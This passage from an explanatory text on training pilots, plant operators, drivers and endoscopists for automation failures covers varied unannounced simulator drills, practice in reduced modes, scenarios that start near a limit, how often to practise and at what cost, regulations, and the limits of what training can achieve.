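*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) tested unpredictable, varied practice as a remedy. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each practised 14 runs with an engine or rudder failure. For the ten in the control group, the instructor announced beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and the runs repeated in blocks. The other ten heard only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in mixed order, and the timing, side and wind varied. After the first run of each pair,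 the instructor explained what had failed and what to do.

All 20 pilots then flew a test that combined familiar failures in a new way. The right engine lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots could no longer correct the uneven thrust at low speed, so they had to work out for themselves how to land. They could come in fast, or use little power and descend steeply.

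The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures during training, but they understood the situation better and performed better in the test. Judging the two methods by how smoothly training went would have led an instructor to choose the less effective one.

The benefit did not extend to another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low and the groups did equally well. Varied practice had therefore taught the pilots about uneven thrust without making them better at handling surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences. For example, if five of the ten control pilots had landed on the runway, the difference between the groups would have been statistically significant only if all ten of the others had landed there. The test also took place in the same session as the training, so it doesn't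 show how long the benefit lasts.

Some airlines also teach routines for recovering from startle. One that Landman and other colleagues tested in a simulator in 2020 is called COOL: calm down, observe, outline, lead. Pilots take a breath and relax their muscles, read out the basic instruments, work out what is happening and then act. Those who had learned it tended to make better decisions later in the scenarios, but the routine distracted some of them from problems that needed immediate action. A routine like this should therefore begin after the first stabilising action. On Air France 447, that would have meant levelling the wings and holding the pitch before starting the routine.

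For drivers, the clearest evidence is that people take over faster the second time. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 1 second. If it lasted, it would cut the share of late drivers from 17.5 to 8 per cent in the earlier example with a 7-second budget. But the gain appeared within one experiment, when the driver had just seen a takeover request and could expect another. It is weak evidence that a driver who practised once at the dealership would respond faster to a first real request a year later.

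Drivers can at least learn the controls. A few minutes of practice would probably have helped the people in Pipkorn's test-track study who let go of the buttons too early. A car could prompt its driver to practice a takeover on a quiet road every few months, and keep the automated mode locked until the driver does.

### What to practise

These results suggest a programme with four kinds of practice, each aimed at a different weakness.

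| Practice | Weakness it addresses | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced and varied failures | Recognising the failure and choosing a response | Simulator |
| Each reduced mode, and the steps between them | Mode confusion | Simulator |
| Scheduled running with the automation off | Loss of manual and mental skills | Real process, with notice |
| Failures that start near a limit | Too little time to diagnose | Simulator |

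**Unannounced failures.** Operators in a simulator know that something will probably fail, so the instructor has to hide what will fail and when. For example, the instructor could divide a two-hour session into eight quarter-hours and start a failure in each with a chance of one in four, whatever has happened before. About one session in ten would then have no failures (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10), and the operator could never conclude that a failure is due or that no more will come. The instructor should also vary the cause while keeping the principle the same, as in Landman's experiment, and explain the principle afterwards. Some failures should come without an alarm.

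Nobody should run a surprise drill by switching off a safeguard on a real process, because the drill could cause an accident if the operator doesn't notice the loss.

**Reduced modes.** In a 2015 conference talk reported by Rosenkrans, the engineer Sunjoo Advani said that crews usually train with the automation fully on or fully off, not with partial failures. That leaves out the states in which operators most easily misjudge what the machine is doing. Airbus pilots should practise in alternate and direct law. Plant operators should practise with the optimiser off, with one loop in manual, and with everything in manual.

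Operators should also practise the change from one mode to the next. The simulator disables a function at an unpredictable moment, and the operator has to say which functions remain before relying on any of them. The score should count wrong beliefs about the mode even when the process stays safe, because such a belief may do no harm until the next failure.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, propose regular periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. They consider some loss of practice reasonable when a machine takes over a task, provided the institution keeps the skills it needs when the machine fails. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately.

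Such an audit needs about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, so a hospital can use it to judge a department but not a single doctor. Simulator tests with known answers are better for assessing individuals. Plants can run similar tests by asking operators to diagnose logged faults without seeing how the automation responded.

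**Near-limit starts**

Training scenarios tend to begin from steady, normal running, but a learned controller may spend much of its time near a limit. In the tank whose valve jumps fully open at disengagement, an operator who always trains at 8 metres has 250 seconds to respond and learns to look for the cause first. At 9.70 metres, where the learned controller actually holds the water, the operator has only 37 seconds, and looking for the cause first is the wrong response.

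Instructors can take the starting states from the controller's log. They can sort the past month's states by how much time an operator would have had, and draw most scenarios from the few per cent with the least time. The safety filter's log is just as useful because it contains the commands the filter rejected. In the simulator, the instructor can switch the filter off and let one of those commands through. Operators then see the errors this particular controller makes, which they would otherwise first see in an emergency. Some scenarios should also start with a hidden fault that the automation has nearly finished compensating for, such as the tank's growing leak.

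Engineers have to repeat this work whenever they retrain the controller, because the new version may approach different limits. They must also check that the simulator is accurate near those limits. Older airliner simulators didn't reproduce full stalls well, and the American regulator had to tighten its simulator standards before airlines could teach stall recovery in them.

### How often to practise, and what it costs

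In the 1971 experiment, mental skills faded over a four-month gap, so a sensible interval between practices is shorter. A plant with five reduced modes and full manual control has six states to cover. If operators have one simulator session a month and practise two states in each session, they practise each state every three months. With two sessions a year and three states in each, they practise each state once a year.

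These intervals are a starting point, because the rate of forgetting depends on the task and on how well the person learned it. It is better to test operators at the start of a session, before any refresher. If most fail on a particular mode, the interval for that mode is too long. Hand-eye skills need practice less often if operators learned them well. New operators who have hardly ever worked without automation may not have, and Casner and colleagues warn that their results would not apply to pilots with weaker initial training.

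Manual running on the real process costs money and adds some risk of its own. It is worth doing as long as

$$h\,c < \lambda\,\Delta p\,H,$$

where $h$ is the hours of manual running a year, $c$ the extra cost of each hour including the added risk, $\lambda$ the number of times a year the automation is lost, $\Delta p$ the amount by which practice reduces the chance of a serious failure, and $H$ the cost of that failure. Take a plant that loses its controller once every two years. If practice cuts the chance of a serious failure from 20 to 10 per cent, and the failure would cost 5 million euros, practice saves 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 million = 250,000 euros a year. At 2,000 euros an hour in lost product, the plant can justify up to 125 hours, or about ten a month. If a simulator gives the same benefit for 500 euros an hour, the plant should use that first and keep live running for what the simulator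 can't reproduce.

In colonoscopy, the same calculation can give the opposite result. If AI raises detection by 4 percentage points, as in the veterans' study, switching it off for one patient in ten lowers the overall rate by 0.4 points. Suppose this practice prevents a 6-point drop in detection whenever the AI is unavailable. That benefit would offset the loss only if the AI were unavailable at least 7 per cent of the time, or about one day in 15. Software rarely fails that often, so practice on recorded videos looks better than withholding the AI from patients. Withholding it could still be worthwhile if reliance also makes doctors worse while the AI is running, as the low rate in the Polish clinics might suggest. In that case, an improvement of less than half a point in every examination would be enough to offset the loss.

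To keep a live session safe, staff should choose a quiet period, move the process well away from its limits, and keep the independent shutdown and alarms on. A second person should be ready to re-engage the automation. If the plant has a learned controller, operators can also run the process on the fallback controller for a shift, which tests the fallback at the same time.

### What regulators require

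The oldest rules require recent experience. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and European rules are similar. These rules cover a part of the flight that pilots still often fly by hand, but they don't test whether pilots can diagnose a false altimeter reading.

Since March 2019, American airlines have also had to train pilots in slow flight by hand, manual flying without reliable airspeed, manual instrument departures and arrivals, and recovery from full stalls and upsets. European airlines must cover startle and surprise in upset training. These requirements address a gap the BEA found after Air France 447, whose copilots had never trained in manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

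The US Federal Aviation Administration encourages pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights but sets no minimum number of hours. Petitt argues that pilots have few opportunities. They have almost none at cruising altitude, where automatic altitude control is compulsory, so they have to practice for a case like flight 447 in a simulator.

American nuclear rules are closer to the programme above. Reactor operators must requalify at least every two years, and the events they practise include the loss of a protective channel and the malfunction of an automatic system that controls the chain reaction. Two years is still a long time between repetitions if mental skills fade in months. Private drivers generally need no training before they use partly automated cars.

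The newest official warning is a briefing on small aircraft that the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group, published on 16 November 2026. It covers controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports the committee's estimate of about 40 such accidents in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal. More than three-quarters of the accidents happen in daylight. The committee sees reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills as contributing factors. It also warns that an autopilot can hold heading and height while ice builds up, fuel becomes unbalanced or a sensor goes wrong, as the autopilot on China Airlines 006 did after an engine failed.

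The committee advises pilots to learn the limits of their automation, know how to disconnect it quickly, fly by hand regularly and take recurrent training. The published figures don't show how many of the accidents involved automation, so they can't be used to estimate how many lives more hand flying would save. If an autopilot has been masking a fault, the aircraft may roll or pitch when the pilot disconnects it, so pilots should practise disconnecting quickly and being ready for that movement together.

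### When there is too little time

Training can shorten a response only so far. The next table uses the same lognormal curve as before. The first column of results shows the untrained driver from the earlier example, and the second assumes that practice saves a second. The third is an optimistic guess for a single, fixed reaction drilled until it is almost a reflex, with a median of 1.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4.

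| Time budget | Late, median 4 s | Late, median 3 s | Late, drilled reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 99% | 97% | 84% |
| 2 s | 88% | 75% | 24% |
| 7 s | 17.5% | 8% | Almost none |

When operators have 7 seconds to respond, training makes a large difference. With 2 seconds, only the drilled reaction helps, and about one person in four is still late. With 1 second, nothing helps much. The car in the previous section falls in that row, since its learned controller could steer it out of its lane in 0.9 seconds. The drilled reaction also works only if the person knows at once which one to use, and a learned controller can fail in ways that the drills didn't cover.

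Training also cannot replace information. FirstEnergy's operators had no sign that their alarms had stopped, and better training would not have given them one, though a habit of checking the alarms every hour might have revealed the failure. When the Air India pilot pushed the stick, the elevators briefly did not respond, and more practice could not have changed that.

Designers should first work out the time budget, using response times from trained operators who did not expect the failure. If the slowest of them would still be too late, the process needs an automatic response or a wider margin rather than more training. The controller should not run without one or the other.
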